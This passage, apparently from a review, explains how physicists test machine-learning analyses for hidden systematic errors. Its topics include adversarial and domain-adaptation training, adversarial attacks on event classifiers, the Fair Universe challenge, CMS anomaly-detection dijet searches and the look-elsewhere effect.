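The second test used the scale variations described above and separated events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets, using 12 measured quantities. Ghosh and Nachman trained on a leading-order simulation, which keeps only the first term of the series, and treated the next-to-leading-order calculation as the truth. When the ordinary network kept 10% of the single-top events, it rejected about 75 W events for each one it accepted. This rejection rate was about 15% lower for single-top events simulated at next-to-leading order. The adversary was then trained to predict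 the scale, which ran from half to twice its usual value, from the network's score. Adversarial training cut the sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more and roughly halved the number of W events rejected for each one accepted, but the difference between the two orders of calculation stayed the same or grew.

These are two simulated examples with small networks, and Ghosh and Nachman found settings that reduced the Pythia–Herwig difference further but gave unstable results. The sizes of the effects may differ in a real analysis, but the reasoning is more general. Comparing two programs was the only way to estimate the uncertainty, and the training removed that check. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because there would always be another untested model. Ghosh and Nachman advise against decorrelating theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete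 set of theory nuisance parameters, and they extend the warning to other kinds of uncertainty-aware training. The proposal in *Beyond Scale Variations* would supply such parameters for the missing terms of a series, but there is no comparable list for fragmentation.

Decorrelation is safer for an effect such as the jet energy scale, where a calibration has measured a single well-defined quantity. A network that does not depend on that quantity really does have a smaller error from it.

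### Adapting a network to real data

Domain adaptation uses an adversary differently. The network trains on simulated events with known answers and on real events without them. The adversary learns to distinguish simulated from real events using the network's internal summary of each one, while the network learns to make those summaries indistinguishable. Nobody has to list the differences between simulation and data in advance, which seems to avoid the weakness of nuisance parameters.

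The method assumes that the quantity of interest has the same distribution in both samples, but in physics that distribution is often what is being measured. Kharuk's cosmic-ray experiment shows the effect of this assumption, because each difference between simulation and "data" can be switched on separately. The table gives the distance between the reconstructed and true energy spectra, which is the average amount the energies would have to move to turn one spectrum into the other, on a scale where 1 is a factor of ten in energy. With a perfect simulation, the distance would be 0.003.

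| Difference between simulation and data | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the electronic pulse | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Fall-off of the signal with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Fall-off and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 |

Adaptation worked very well when the simulation had the right spectrum. When only the spectrum differed, the untreated network was already correct, and adaptation pulled the measured spectrum towards the simulated one. When the physics and the spectrum were both wrong, the best adapted result was no closer to the truth than the untreated one. The untreated network had compressed the spectrum, and adaptation stretched it too far. With all three differences present and a badly wrong assumed spectrum, adaptation produced errors several times larger than those of the untreated network.

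The adversary's loss settled at the value for indistinguishable samples whether or not adaptation had succeeded, so it could not be used to detect a failure. A physicist could therefore publish the simulation's assumption as if it were a measurement.

Kharuk's remedy is to reweight the simulated events during training so that their predicted spectrum matches the one predicted for the data, which leaves no difference in spectrum for the adversary to use. With a large error in the assumed spectrum, this reduced the distance from 0.09–0.29 to 0.03–0.09, depending on the fall-off. With the correct spectrum, reweighting did worse than ordinary adaptation, giving a distance of about 0.05 compared with 0.008–0.030. The weights come from the network's own predictions, so an initial error can reinforce itself. In one set of tests, the result grew worse as the assumed spectrum moved further from the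 truth.

Kharuk also proposes a test of whether to adapt at all. A separate network learns to compress and rebuild simulated events, then does the same with real ones. The error was the same for both when only the spectrum differed, and about 20 times larger for the "data" when the pulse shape or fall-off differed. These results come from a toy detector with a known answer, so the numbers do not transfer to real observatories. The bias is still a serious concern for any measurement of a spectrum, because it comes from the information the adversary receives.

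### The Fair Universe challenge

Groups that develop these methods usually test them on different data, which makes the results hard to compare. The Fair Universe challenge, a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gave all entrants the same problem. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the results.

Participants had to measure how often Higgs bosons decay to two tau leptons. They reported the result as the signal strength μ, the number of signal events divided by the number the Standard Model predicts, with a 68% confidence interval. The main background, Z bosons that decay in the same way, is about a thousand times more common. The simulated dataset had 28 variables per event and was meant to hold at least 200 times as many events as the LHC equivalent.

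The organisers then altered the test data with six nuisance parameters whose values they kept secret. Three changed measured quantities: the energy scale of tau leptons, the energy scale of jets, and the low-energy part of the missing momentum. The other three changed the amounts of total background and of two rarer background processes. Participants received a program that could apply the same six shifts to their training data.

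Scoring rewarded narrow intervals, but only honest ones. The organisers ran each entry on 100 artificial experiments with a given μ between 0.1 and 3, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. They repeated this for 1,000 values of μ in the final phase. The score was

−log(average width × penalty),

where the penalty was 1 for a coverage near 68.27% and much larger for entries that were overconfident or too cautious. The penalty had to tolerate some variation, because 100 experiments measure the coverage only to about 5 percentage points.

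In the public phase, a team from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna (HEPHY) led with a score of 0.878, followed by Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois with 0.823 and Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University with 0.179. If the logarithm is natural and none of the scores includes a penalty, they correspond to average widths of about 0.42, 0.44 and 0.84. The organisers then tested all entries on new data. HEPHY and Elsharkawy were too close to rank reliably, so they shared first place.

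The two winning methods had little in common. HEPHY used machine learning to model the systematic effects without sorting events into bins, while Elsharkawy used normalising flows, networks that learn a probability distribution. The contest did not identify a single best approach, but it showed that quite different ones can compete under a test that penalises false confidence. This test is stricter than the usual one, which compares classifiers by how well they separate signal from background.

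But the participants knew which six effects to expect and had the code that produced them, whereas no one has a complete list of the effects in a real detector. The challenge measured how well a method handles known imperfections of unknown size, so an entry with perfect coverage could still fail on an effect outside those six.

### Effects that nobody parameterised

All the methods in this section share that limit, because they cover only the differences that someone has put into the nuisance parameters, the training samples or the comparison between programs. Domain adaptation does not require anyone to list the differences, but it relies instead on an assumption about the quantity being measured. More simulated events, a larger ensemble or a better fit cannot account for an effect that nobody has represented.

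A fit can look good even when its model omits an effect, because another parameter can absorb it. Suppose a detector fault adds 5% to the background in the control region and nothing in the signal region. The fit contains a parameter for the jet energy scale that changes the background in both regions by 5% per unit. The fit will move that parameter to about +1, an ordinary value that would not concern reviewers. The model will then match the control region but predict 5% too much background in the signal region. If the true background there is 4,000 events, the prediction will be 4,200, and a real signal of 200 events will be hidden.

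The nuisance parameter's value has a plausible explanation, since one calibration in three is off by at least one standard deviation. To find the fault, the team would have to check the jet energy scale in an independent sample, or test the whole analysis on data that a colleague has altered without telling them how.

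## Testing for errors that standard checks miss

A team that tests its analysis on altered data has to decide what to alter, but the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody has thought of. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues separate known unknowns, such as detector resolution, from unknown unknowns. Physicists can include a known unknown in the uncertainty, but they may not be aware that an unknown unknown exists.

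Even a known source of error can be partly unaccounted for. Physicists know that their picture of the proton's internal structure is imprecise, and they take its uncertainty from fits to earlier experiments. Those fits depend on a particular functional form and a particular choice of experiments. If either is inadequate, the stated uncertainty may be too small.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues include both the causes and the resulting distributions in that process. Physicists can test only the distributions, so a model can pass every available test and still be misspecified.

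Suppose a simulation produces 10% too many background collisions, and its detector model records 9% fewer of them than the real detector would. The two errors nearly cancel (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1.00), so the predicted count agrees with the data in the control region. But if the team uses the same detector model for its signal, it will underestimate the signal efficiency and report a signal rate about 10% too high.

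Cosmologists have an additional problem because they can observe only one Universe. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) explains that a single observation can prove a simulator wrong only if it lies outside the range of what the simulator produces. Checking one variable at a time makes such an observation harder to spot. If two quantities are always nearly equal in the simulations and each ranges from 0 to 10, an observation of 2 and 8 is far outside the simulated range, although each value is ordinary by itself.

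### Three families of tests

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend combining goodness-of-fit tests, data splitting and closure tests, because each can miss errors that the others find.

A goodness-of-fit test compares the data with the model's prediction. The usual χ² test does this for a histogram. To compare many variables at once, physicists can train a classifier to tell real events from simulated ones, then test it on events it has not seen. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 10,000 test events, random variation in the accuracy is about 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% would be a four-sigma sign of a difference.

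A classifier can find errors in correlations that nobody has plotted, but its results are harder to interpret. For a χ² test, physicists know how much variation to expect from chance. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) points out that the expected variation for a classifier test depends on the network's design and the sample size, so they have to estimate it empirically. An accuracy of 50% may also mean only that the classifier was too simple, or had too few training events, to find a difference.

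The team cannot tell from a higher accuracy which part of the model is wrong or whether the error affects the result. With enough events, the classifier will detect imperfections the team already knows about. *Learning new physics from an imperfect machine* (2022) accounts for these imperfections in a neural-network search for new physics by treating the known uncertainties as nuisance parameters. In a signal region, the difference the classifier detects may come from the new particle the team is looking for.

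Data splitting tests whether a model that fits one part of the data also fits another. A random split can reveal overfitting, but splitting by a physical property such as energy range, or by experiment, tests the physics more strictly. For example, cosmologists fit a model to the oldest light in the Universe and use it to predict observations of the much later Universe. The predicted expansion rate disagrees with direct measurements, and physicists still dispute whether the cause is new physics or a systematic error. ATLAS and CMS also check each other's results by analysing similar data independently, without sharing results before publication. None of these comparisons can reveal an error that both sides share, such as one from a program that ATLAS and CMS both use to simulate a background.

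In a closure test, physicists run the whole method on artificial data with a known answer. This works well for finding mistakes in the software or the statistical procedure. But the artificial data usually come from the same simulation used to train the model, so errors in the simulation cancel. Suppose the simulated efficiency is 70% and the true one is 60%. A team that simulates 1,000 signal events will find 700, divide by 0.7 and recover 1,000. With 1,000 real signal events, it would find 600 and report 857.

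A team can make a test on artificial data more demanding by generating the data with different physics and measuring how much of the difference the method absorbs. Injection tests, which add artificial signals, and coverage tests can also miss errors in a simulation when they rely on it.

### Altering events to change a classifier's answer

Some physicists have tried to measure how much damage an undetected error could do. They use adversarial attacks, a technique from AI security research in which an algorithm searches for small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer.

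Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagined a demon that knows every detail of a classifier and alters events before the detector records them. They trained networks to separate Z boson jets from ordinary jets, then changed each particle's momentum by up to 1% and its angles by up to 0.01, always in the direction that made a Z jet look more ordinary. The expected significance of a search fell by about 30%.

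That attack changed only the signal and did not have to pass any checks. In a second attack, Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to disguise signal jets without visibly changing the background. In a mock control region, the jets' mass, momentum and classifier score all agreed with the unaltered simulation. A team could therefore validate its background, still reject most of a real signal, and publish a false exclusion.

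CONSERVAttack, which Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, introduced, applies this idea to the checks that physicists commonly make. Its main test used simulated Higgs boson events with 30 input variables and a classifier with 42,163 parameters. For each variable in each event, the algorithm works out which direction of change would increase the classifier's error, tries several sizes of change and chooses the one with the smallest value of

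α D_JS + β Δ_F.

D_JS is the distance between the variable's histograms before and after the change, and Δ_F is the relative change in the table of pairwise correlations. The constants α and β set the balance between them. The algorithm calculates both quantities for the whole sample, so it can change an individual event by more than measurement error could, as long as the overall distributions stay similar.

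Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting values and attacked each one. On average, the attack changed 89% of the classifications. D_JS stayed below 0.02 in all but one run, and Δ_F stayed below 0.2. In a second task, separating two kinds of jets using 87 inputs, the attack changed 67.5% of the classifications.

Bechtle and colleagues had no fixed threshold for an acceptable D_JS, so they judged the agreement partly by looking at the plots. By a rough calculation, a distance of 0.02 corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% per bin. That can fall within ordinary systematic uncertainties, but it would be noticeable in a well-modelled histogram with thousands of events per bin. The average distance in the jet task was 0.045, or roughly 13% per bin, which is harder to miss.

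Another version of the test was closer to a real analysis. It applied the restrictions only in a control region and let the algorithm change events elsewhere freely. The algorithm changed nearly 80% of all classifications. This result is weak evidence about the network, because almost any classifier would fail if its inputs could change without limit. But it shows that checks in a control region can guarantee little about events outside it.

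### Training against the attack

Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences. The first, adversarial training, adds altered events with their correct labels to the training sample and retrains the network. They tested it mainly with events altered to mislead other networks of the same design, since an error in a simulation would not be tailored to one network. These events changed about 70% of the original networks' answers. After adversarial training, they changed about 20% on average, or 15% if the team picked the best of ten rounds of training.

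The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Bechtle and colleagues made the test events by attacking the original networks. A new attack on the retrained network would probably change more of its answers. The researchers acknowledge that a network is very hard to protect from an attacker who knows its parameters, and that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary events if the network already had plenty of data.

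The second defence is a detector, a separate network trained to distinguish altered events from unaltered ones. Removing the events it flagged left only 5% to 8% of the altered events misclassified. A network that examines all the variables together can therefore detect an attack that plots of single variables and tables of correlations miss.

They propose that the team add no further uncertainty if the figure that remains after this step lies within the systematic uncertainties already derived from physical causes and the detector flags a similar share of real and simulated events. Otherwise, the team should look for a missing physical cause and, if it finds none, consider an additional uncertainty.

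This rule compares two different quantities. The percentage of changed classifications includes both signal events that become background and background events that become signal, whereas a systematic uncertainty applies to an efficiency or an expected number of events. The two kinds of change can partly cancel in an event count. To measure the effect on the final result, a team would have to run the altered events through its whole analysis.

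### A stricter attack

In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (May 2026) tested smaller and more realistic changes. They assigned each variable an uncertainty, such as 2% for a particle's momentum and 0.1% for its angles, and limited each change to three times that uncertainty. The algorithm also penalised visible changes to the histograms and shifts that went mostly in one direction.

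They then trained a classifier to tell altered events from unaltered ones. In the top-quark task, it scored 0.495 ± 0.002, where 0.5 means guessing. A classifier like this would have detected the events altered by CONSERVAttack.

Only 2% to 3% of classifications changed. The table shows the effect on signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection rate. For comparison, the last column gives the loss for a simple selection based on a few thresholds.

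| Task | Network parameters | Efficiency, unaltered events | Loss, network (percentage points) | Loss, simple selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs against W boson pairs | about 7,000 | 60.0% | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| Quark jets against gluon jets | about 100,000 | 79.4% | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |
| Missing momentum above 60 GeV | about 400,000 | 49.0% | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

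Flek and colleagues conclude that neural networks are sensitive to hidden changes and that simple selections are nearly immune. However, the contrast is clear only in the top-quark task, and the comparison favours the simple selections because the algorithm optimised its changes to mislead the networks. Changes that target the selection thresholds might affect the simple selections more.

The smallest network lost the most efficiency. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relied on a few dominant variables, while the larger ones based their decisions on many tracks. This is plausible, but the three networks also had different tasks and inputs, so the study cannot separate these effects. When the team trained each network on a mixture of altered and unaltered events, the difference in efficiency between the two kinds of event became small.

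One proposal is to treat the loss in signal efficiency as a conservative estimate of a systematic uncertainty, within limits that the team sets in advance from the detector's known resolution. In the top-quark task, a drop from 60% to 58% would make a measured signal rate about 3% too low, though this bias is not guaranteed to occur in real data.

### How large would a hidden error have to be?

Unlike an adversarial attack, which starts from a classifier, the method in *The DL Advocate* (Golutvin, Iniukhin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a surprising result. It assumes the Standard Model is right and searches for an error in the detector efficiency that would explain the result and still be consistent with the control measurements.

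For a simplified particle decay, the method works like this:

1. **Describe the error.** A weight w(x) gives the true efficiency divided by the assumed one for an event with properties x, such as the momenta of its particles. A weight of 1 everywhere means that the assumed efficiency is correct.
2. **Train a network.** It learns to distinguish the signal decay from the control decays using x, and w(x) is a weighted sum of its outputs.
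3. **Set the limits.** In the example, the efficiency for one control decay may be wrong by up to 3%, and the ratio of the efficiencies for two control decays by up to 1%.
4. **Find the largest error.** An optimiser adjusts the weights and the network to shift the signal efficiency as far as possible within those limits.

Whether a check on control decays catches an error in the signal efficiency depends on how closely the control decays resemble the signal. Suppose the true efficiency for slow particles is 20% lower than the simulated one. If 10% of the control events and 60% of the signal events contain slow particles, the control efficiency is off by 2%, which passes the check, but the signal efficiency is off by 12%. Golutvin and colleagues similarly found that large errors could go undetected when the signal occupied a different range of momenta and angles from the controls, but almost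 none could when the ranges overlapped. Checking the control decays separately at different momenta would also have revealed most of the large errors.

They then studied P₅′, a number that describes the angles between the particles when a B⁰ meson decays to a K*⁰ meson and two muons. LHCb had measured −0.439 ± 0.117, which differs from the Standard Model predictions by 30% to 40%. They let the muon efficiency vary with momentum differently for each muon and found an error that shifted P₅′ by 0.24, enough to explain the discrepancy. But the same error would have shifted P₅′ by 0.15 in a control decay through the J/ψ, where the measurement uncertainty is only about 0.0015. Once they required the control decay to agree, the largest possible shift in P₅′ for the signal decay was about 0.01.

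Golutvin and colleagues used a fast simulation and assumed that the efficiency changes linearly with momentum, so their result is good evidence against only that kind of error. They also left out backgrounds. The same search would probably have missed the cause of LHCb's R_K anomaly, misidentified hadrons, because they barely affected the J/ψ decays used as the control. The method could in principle include backgrounds, but someone would have to decide which ones to add.

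### Uncertainty or diagnostic

These methods show which errors a given set of checks would miss, but not whether a simulation contains them. An attack computes its changes from the network, whereas errors in a simulation have unrelated causes, such as a wrong estimate of the material in the detector. If a score depends linearly on 30 inputs, an error in a random direction will typically move it less than a fifth as far as the worst error of the same size (1/√30 ≈ 0.18).

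Events altered to mislead one network also misled most others of the same design, so the weakness is not specific to one set of parameters. However, when Bechtle and colleagues ran their detector of altered events on real CMS collisions from 2012, it accepted roughly 80% of them at strict settings, about the same share as for unaltered simulated events. The results varied more from run to run for real events, but they found no sign that real collisions resemble the altered ones.

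Calling the result of an attack an upper bound is also misleading without specifying which changes the bound covers. Nachman and Shimmin's demon could not add particles to a jet, and the stricter attack could not change a momentum by more than three times its uncertainty. A network that withstands the changes these attacks can make may still fail if the simulation omits a process.

Adding the worst case to the error bar reduces the analysis's sensitivity. In the example at the start, a 20% background uncertainty reduced a five-sigma signal to about two sigma. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that inflated uncertainties also make results harder to interpret, and a large enough error bar can make a wrong model appear to agree with the data. The stricter attack varies momenta within uncertainties that the team probably already includes as nuisance parameters, so adding its full result could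 count part of the same effect twice.

An attack therefore seems more useful as a diagnostic when a team has measured its classifier's pass rates on suitable real events. Using the attack to set an additional uncertainty makes more sense when the pass rate comes from simulation, no similar real events exist, and the attack's changes stay within measured uncertainties and are missed by a classifier trained to find them.

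Neutrino astronomers have already used an adversarial attack to decide which events deserve a closer look. In 2024 IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, a rare type, with an expected background of 0.5 events. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) varied the recorded light signals to see how much change would make the network reject each candidate. The network rejected one after changes within the assumed measurement uncertainty of 10%. It rejected the other six only when the uncertainty was set to around 100%, which the experiment rules out. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos were usually as easy to flip as the one fragile candidate, while real tau neutrinos usually behaved like the other six. The expected background gives a 39% chance of at least one background event, so a single fragile candidate is consistent with the published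 estimate.

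## Searching for anomalies

Some searches now apply the idea behind the anomaly triggers to recorded data. A network picks out unusual collisions, and physicists check whether they contain an excess. But a selection learned from the data can create an excess by itself, or work so poorly on a weak signal that the team wrongly excludes a real particle.

### The bump hunt

Most of these searches end with a bump hunt. When a heavy particle decays into two jets, the combined mass of the jets is close to the particle's mass, so many such decays produce a cluster of events near that mass. Ordinary collisions produce pairs of jets at every mass, in numbers that fall steadily as the mass increases. Physicists plot the number of events against mass, fit a smooth curve and look for a narrow range where the data rise above it.

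The CMS Collaboration's *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024) describes the experiment's first search of this kind with machine learning. It models the background as

dN/dm = P₀ (1 − x)^P₁ / x^(P₂ + P₃ log x + P₄ log² x),

where m is the mass of the jet pair and x is m divided by the collision energy of 13 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). CMS fits the values of P to the data and leaves out P₃ and P₄ unless they improve the fit significantly. It then fits the curve again with a narrow peak added, and the improvement gives the local significance at that mass. CMS repeats this from 1.8 to 6 TeV in steps of 100 GeV.

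A bump hunt can estimate the background by fitting a curve to the data instead of simulating it, but the choice of curve matters, as the 750 GeV excess showed. CMS therefore generated artificial data from a different formula and fitted the data with its own formula. The error in the fitted signal was usually less than half the statistical uncertainty and never more than the full uncertainty.

### How a selection can create a bump

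The fit assumes that the background is still smooth after the selection. If a network keeps a larger share of ordinary events at some masses than at others, it changes the shape of the spectrum. Physicists call this mass sculpting.

CMS recorded about 100,000 jet pairs with masses between 3,013 and 3,682 GeV. A network that kept 1% of events at every mass would leave about 1,000 of them, with a chance variation of about 32. If it kept 1.1% in this range and 1% elsewhere, the 100 extra events would be a 3.2 sigma excess without any new particle.

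An autoencoder is prone to a broader version of this problem. Like the anomaly triggers, it tends to give rare, energetic events high scores, so a fixed threshold would keep a growing share of events as the mass rises. CMS prevents this with quantile regression, which trains a second network to find a threshold s(m) that the same fraction q of events exceeds at every mass:

P(score > s(m) | m) = q.

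When q is 10%, the selection keeps a tenth of the events at each mass, so the spectrum's shape doesn't change. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis used the same idea when they made their trigger's threshold depend on momentum.

Quantile regression could also erase a real signal. If a new particle adds many high-scoring events at 3 TeV, a threshold that follows the data too closely will rise there until only 10% pass again. CMS splits the data into parts and sets the threshold for each part from the others. A real signal would still appear in every part, so CMS also smooths the threshold with a cubic curve, which cannot easily follow a narrow peak.

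### Learning from two mixed samples

An autoencoder learns what ordinary jets look like, but it has no information about the signal. Classification without labels (CWoLa) can learn about the signal from the data. Physicists choose a mass window where a particle might be and train a classifier to distinguish events inside the window from events in the sidebands, without needing to know which events are signal.

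Suppose that a fraction f of the events in the window are signal and that the sidebands contain only background. For an event whose jets have properties x, the ideal classifier learns the ratio

R(x) = p_window(x) / p_sidebands(x) = (1 − f) + f × p_S(x)/p_B(x),

where p_S and p_B are the probabilities of x for signal and background. The best possible signal classifier would rank events by p_S/p_B. Since R rises whenever p_S/p_B rises, the two classifiers put events in the same order. If f is 1%, an event 100 times more typical of signal than of background has R = 1.99, and an event equally typical of both has R = 1. A little signal in the sidebands does not change the order, as long as the window has a larger share.

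This argument requires the background to look the same in the window and the sidebands. If it does not, the first term becomes (1 − f) × r(x), where r(x) is how common background events like x are in the window relative to the sidebands. Suppose f is only 0.1%. An event 30 times more typical of signal than of background then has R = 1.03, but a background event of a kind that is 5% more common in the window has R = 1.05, so the classifier ranks the background event higher. It will tend to select ordinary events from the window, which creates a bump where the search is testing for one, and it will be worse at finding a real signal.

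The obvious risk is that the classifier learns jet momentum, which is higher in heavier jet pairs. CMS left momentum out of the classifier's inputs, but other jet properties vary with it, so the team also weighted the training jets to give both samples the same momentum distribution. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) reports that, in simulated background, the selection strongly distorted the mass spectrum without the weights and left it smooth with them.

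### Five methods in parallel

CMS ran five methods because nobody knows which would suit an unknown particle. All five target a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a single wide jet. Such a jet often has several cores, called prongs, whereas an ordinary jet usually has one.

| Method | What it trains on | Which events it selects | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
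| VAE-QR (autoencoder with quantile regression) | Jets from a control region | Those where both jets are hard to rebuild | 10% |
| CWoLa Hunting | Window against sidebands | Those where at least one jet resembles the window sample | 1–5%, rising with mass |
| Tag N' Train | Window jets with an unusual partner, against background-like jets | Those where both jets resemble the window sample | 1–5%, rising with mass |
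| CATHODE | Window events against artificial background | Those least like the artificial background | 1% |
| QUAK | Simulated signals and simulated background | Those that resemble a simulated signal and not the background | Varies with mass |

In his summary of the search, Vami says every method kept 1% of events, which is correct for CATHODE and for some of the mass windows in two other methods.

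**Tag N' Train** is designed to raise the signal fraction f before training. An autoencoder scores one jet of each pair in the window. The other jet goes into the signal-rich sample if that score is in the top 20%, and into the background sample if it is in the lowest 40%. In ordinary collisions the two jets' scores are nearly unrelated, but in the decays CMS is looking for, both jets should be unusual.

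**CATHODE** replaces the sidebands with artificial events. A generative model learns how the jets' properties change with mass outside the window, interpolates into the window and produces four times as many background events as there are real ones. The method therefore allows the properties to depend on mass, but it relies on an accurate interpolation. CMS also ran CATHODE-b, which adds b-tagging scores to the inputs.

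QUAK needs examples of possible signals, which CMS simulated in six groups. When the team removed a signal from the examples, QUAK's sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%. Its results may therefore look better for the simulated signals than they would for a signal missing from the examples.

A seemingly harmless programming convention can spoil an artificial background. *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection in Events with a Higgs Boson* (Cheng, Demers and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for events with a Higgs boson that decays to two photons. When an event has fewer than two jets, the search fills in the missing jet properties with zeros. In the distribution of each property, the zeros form a sharp spike that generative models reproduce badly. A classifier can use the mismatch to separate real data from the artificial background and create a false excess. The search avoids this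 by using an autoencoder to compress the nine inputs into four smoother numbers.

They then trained classifiers on simulated data without a signal and found that these did no better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve close to 0.5. This check is useful, but it averages over all events, whereas a search uses only those with the highest scores. A classifier that accepted 1.1% of the data and 1% of the artificial background, and could not separate the rest, would have an area of 0.5005. The same mismatch produced the 3.2 sigma excess described above.

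### What the search found

CMS applied the methods to 138 inverse femtobarns of data from 2016 to 2018. In that much data, a process with a cross section (a measure of how often collisions produce it) of one femtobarn would have occurred about 138 times. Three of the methods trained separate classifiers in up to 12 overlapping mass windows.

| Method | Largest local excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
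| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE-QR | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| Tag N' Train, CWoLa Hunting | none above 1.5 sigma | |

CMS did not regard any of these as significant. It compared the sensitivity of its methods with that of an inclusive search, which uses the same events without examining the structure of the jets. The gain was largest for a signal with six prongs in each jet, where the best method could discover a particle with a cross section 6.4 times smaller than the inclusive search could. The expected exclusion limit for that signal improved by a factor of up to 7.1.

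For other signals, the anomaly methods did worse than the inclusive search. When only one of the two jets was unusual and the particle had a mass of 3 TeV, the best method set limits two to three times weaker. A dedicated search for one of the other signals also did better than all five anomaly methods.

The methods often select different events. In one simulated test with a two-prong signal, Tag N' Train selected 46% of the signal events that CATHODE found, and CWoLa Hunting selected 4%. CATHODE kept half of the signal and 1% of the background, which multiplies the significance of an excess by 0.5/√0.01 = 5. VAE-QR kept 12% of the signal at the same background level, for a factor of 1.2.

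### Finding the top quark without labels

CMS tested the approach on a particle known to be in the data, the top quark. Pairs of top quarks made up about 1% of a sample of energetic jet pairs in the relevant range of jet mass. The team used the mass of one jet to define a window and trained a classifier on the properties of the other. This keeps the selection from distorting the mass distribution, because the two jets are nearly independent in background events. The team kept the 0.1% of events with the highest scores.

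A clear top-quark peak appeared in the 105–220 GeV and 145–250 GeV windows, and a simple estimate put its significance above 10 sigma. The classifier did not learn to recognise top quarks with a window of 65–150 GeV, although the data contained them and some of their jets have masses near 80 GeV. Requiring a sign of a b quark in the first jet raised the top-quark share to 2.5% and produced a better classifier in the 105–220 GeV window. The best version improved the significance only about 15% less than a network trained on labelled simulations did.

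The test shows that the method can find a real particle, but a 1% signal is relatively strong. Among 100,000 events, that would be 1,000 events, already a 3.2 sigma excess before any selection. Machine learning is most needed for weaker signals.

CMS also used the sample to practise identifying an unknown particle. The most anomalous jets had three prongs and signs of a b quark, as top-quark jets should. But their mass peaked at about 190 GeV, compared with about 175 GeV for the top quark (Vami gives 173 GeV), and CMS had not calibrated the jet mass for this test. CMS warns that this type of classifier biases the sample by selecting the background events that most resemble the signal. If the network favours jets near 190 GeV, for example, the ordinary jets it selects will also cluster near that mass. Physicists can use the sample to roughly describe a new particle, but they would need to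 correct for this background before measuring its mass.

### Counting the places searched

A 2.9 sigma excess has a p-value of about 0.0019, or roughly 1 in 530. In N independent trials, the probability of at least one excess that large is

1 − (1 − 0.0019)^N.

The probability of at least one fluctuation this large in 50 independent trials is about 9%, equivalent to a global significance of only 1.3 sigma. Fifty trials would correspond to ten independent masses tested with five independent methods. CMS searched 43 masses with six versions of the methods, or 258 combinations. If all were independent, the probability would be nearly 40%.

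The 50 tests, from five methods at ten masses, are not independent. The detector blurs a particle's mass by about 80 to 200 GeV, so neighbouring masses share many of the same events. If all five methods always reacted to the same fluctuations, only the ten masses would count as trials, and the probability of at least one such excess arising by chance would be 1.9% instead of 9%. CMS measured a correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train, which use the same inputs, and mostly weaker correlations between other pairs. This suggests that using several methods adds a substantial number of trials, but the correlation between scores does not directly give the correlation between excesses.

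Agreement between related methods is weak evidence of a signal. CATHODE and CATHODE-b both had their largest excess at 2.3 TeV, but they analyse the same collisions and share four of their inputs.

The reliable solution, which Grosso and colleagues describe in their review of the look-elsewhere effect, is to run the whole search on many artificial datasets without a signal and record the largest excess in each. If 9 out of 100 datasets produce at least 2.9 sigma, the global p-value of a 2.9-sigma excess is about 9%, whatever the correlations. This takes a lot of computing. According to CMS's description, CWoLa Hunting alone requires 1,440 trained networks (12 windows × five parts of the data × four choices of validation sample × two jets × three attempts at each), so a hundred artificial datasets would require 144,000. Confirming a global five-sigma result directly would require many millions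 of datasets.

Grosso and colleagues also ask physicists to state what counts as "elsewhere", which could be one mass spectrum, a group of related searches or everything a laboratory does. The same excess becomes less significant as this definition widens.

### Trials hidden inside the training

A flexible network adds trials that no one can count. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) demonstrated this with data drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve with no signal. The researchers divided the data into 25 bins, chose the one with the greatest excess and calculated its p-value from the same data. This amounts to reporting the smallest of 25 p-values as if it were the only one. By the formula above, a result of 2.9 sigma or more would turn up about 4.6% of the time instead of 0.19%. Neural networks produced the same kind of error without explicit bins,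 because training had already found the regions where the data happened to fluctuate upwards.

Training on half the data and testing on the other half gave correct p-values, but it left less data for each step. Many searches therefore use k-folding. They split the data into k parts and, as ATLAS does with GN2, apply each network only to the part it was not trained on. CMS used five parts for its three window-based methods.

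K-folding reduces the problem but does not remove it. A small fluctuation usually disappears when the data are split, but a large one is likely to be present in several parts. The networks then select the same region each time, and the combined p-value is too small. The error is therefore worst for the largest excesses, which a team might announce. Hein, Nachman and Shih still consider k-folding a good compromise between accuracy and sensitivity. Their tests compared event counts with a known background, so the size of the error may differ in a search that fits a mass spectrum.

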